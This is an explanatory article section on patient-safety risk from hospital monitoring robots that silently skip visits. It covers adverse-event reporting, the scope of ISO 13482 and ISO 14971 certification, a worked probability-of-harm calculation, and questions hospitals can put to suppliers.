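A single ward can't learn much from its own cases. Suppose a robot makes 24 visits a night and skips one in 1,000 without alerting anyone, or about nine a year. If 1% of patients are deteriorating at the time of a visit, the robot will skip a deteriorating patient about once in 11 years. A manufacturer with 100 such robots should expect about nine of these cases a year. To see the pattern early, someone has to collect the harmless skips from many wards.

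Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose a standard system for reporting adverse events with surgical robots. In a similar system for monitoring robots, the most useful field on the report form would be how staff discovered the failure. A hospital that reports only what its alarms detect will record motor faults and flat batteries but miss most silent failures. To find these, every ward could compare the robot's planned visits with the charted readings once a day and count the differences, whether or not anyone was harmed.

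### What a certificate proves

Hospitals often ask suppliers for certificates, and one standard likely to come up is ISO 13482, which deals with robots that work close to people. Its 2014 edition addresses hazards of personal care robots, such as collisions, instability and unexpected movement, but excludes robots that are medical devices. A revision extends the standard to service robots more generally, so a hospital should check which edition and what type of robot a certificate covers.

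Because of the exclusion, a certificate under the 2014 edition can't replace an assessment under device law.

ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, sets out how manufacturers of medical devices should manage risk. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, decides which risks are acceptable, and reduces the others. It then reviews the remaining risk and continues to collect information while hospitals use the device. The probability of harm has two parts:

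probability of harm = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and *P*₂ is the probability that it leads to harm. For a skipped visit to a deteriorating patient, the figures above give *P*₁ = 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 visits. If one in five of these patients suffers serious harm from the delay, *P*₂ is 0.2, and serious harm occurs once in 500,000 visits. If 100 robots together make 876,000 visits a year, one or two patients a year would be seriously harmed.

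The manufacturer largely controls *P*₁, but *P*₂ depends on the ward. A nurse who looks in at 03:00 may catch the problem, so a manufacturer that assumes hourly nurse visits will calculate a low risk. If the hospital then buys the robot to replace those visits, the calculation no longer applies. The hospital should therefore ask what the manufacturer assumed about staffing and other monitoring.

ISO 14971 also ranks ways of reducing risk, with safe design first, then protective measures, then information for users. In the skipped-bed case, a safe design would prevent the software from marking a round as complete while a reading is missing. An alert after 30 minutes would be a protective measure. The warning on page 84 is information for users, the weakest of the three, and a manufacturer that relied on it would need a good reason for not changing the software.

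Following ISO 14971 shows that a manufacturer worked through the hazards it identified, but not that it identified every hazard. The standard also sets no general limit for acceptable risk. Under EU device law, a device that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements that the standard covers, but no others.

A robot can be certified for safe movement even though nobody has assessed what happens to patients when it stops monitoring them. This is most likely with a robot sold as a machine and later used for observation rounds. The essential performance rules in IEC 60601-1 could close this gap if the robot counts as medical equipment, and IEEE 7009-2024 could help whether or not it does. Without waiting for the robot to be classified, a hospital can ask, before signing the contract, for the page of the risk file that covers what happens if the robot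 misses a patient. If there isn't one, the supplier should write it with the ward's nurses, including how long a missed reading can go unnoticed and who takes over.
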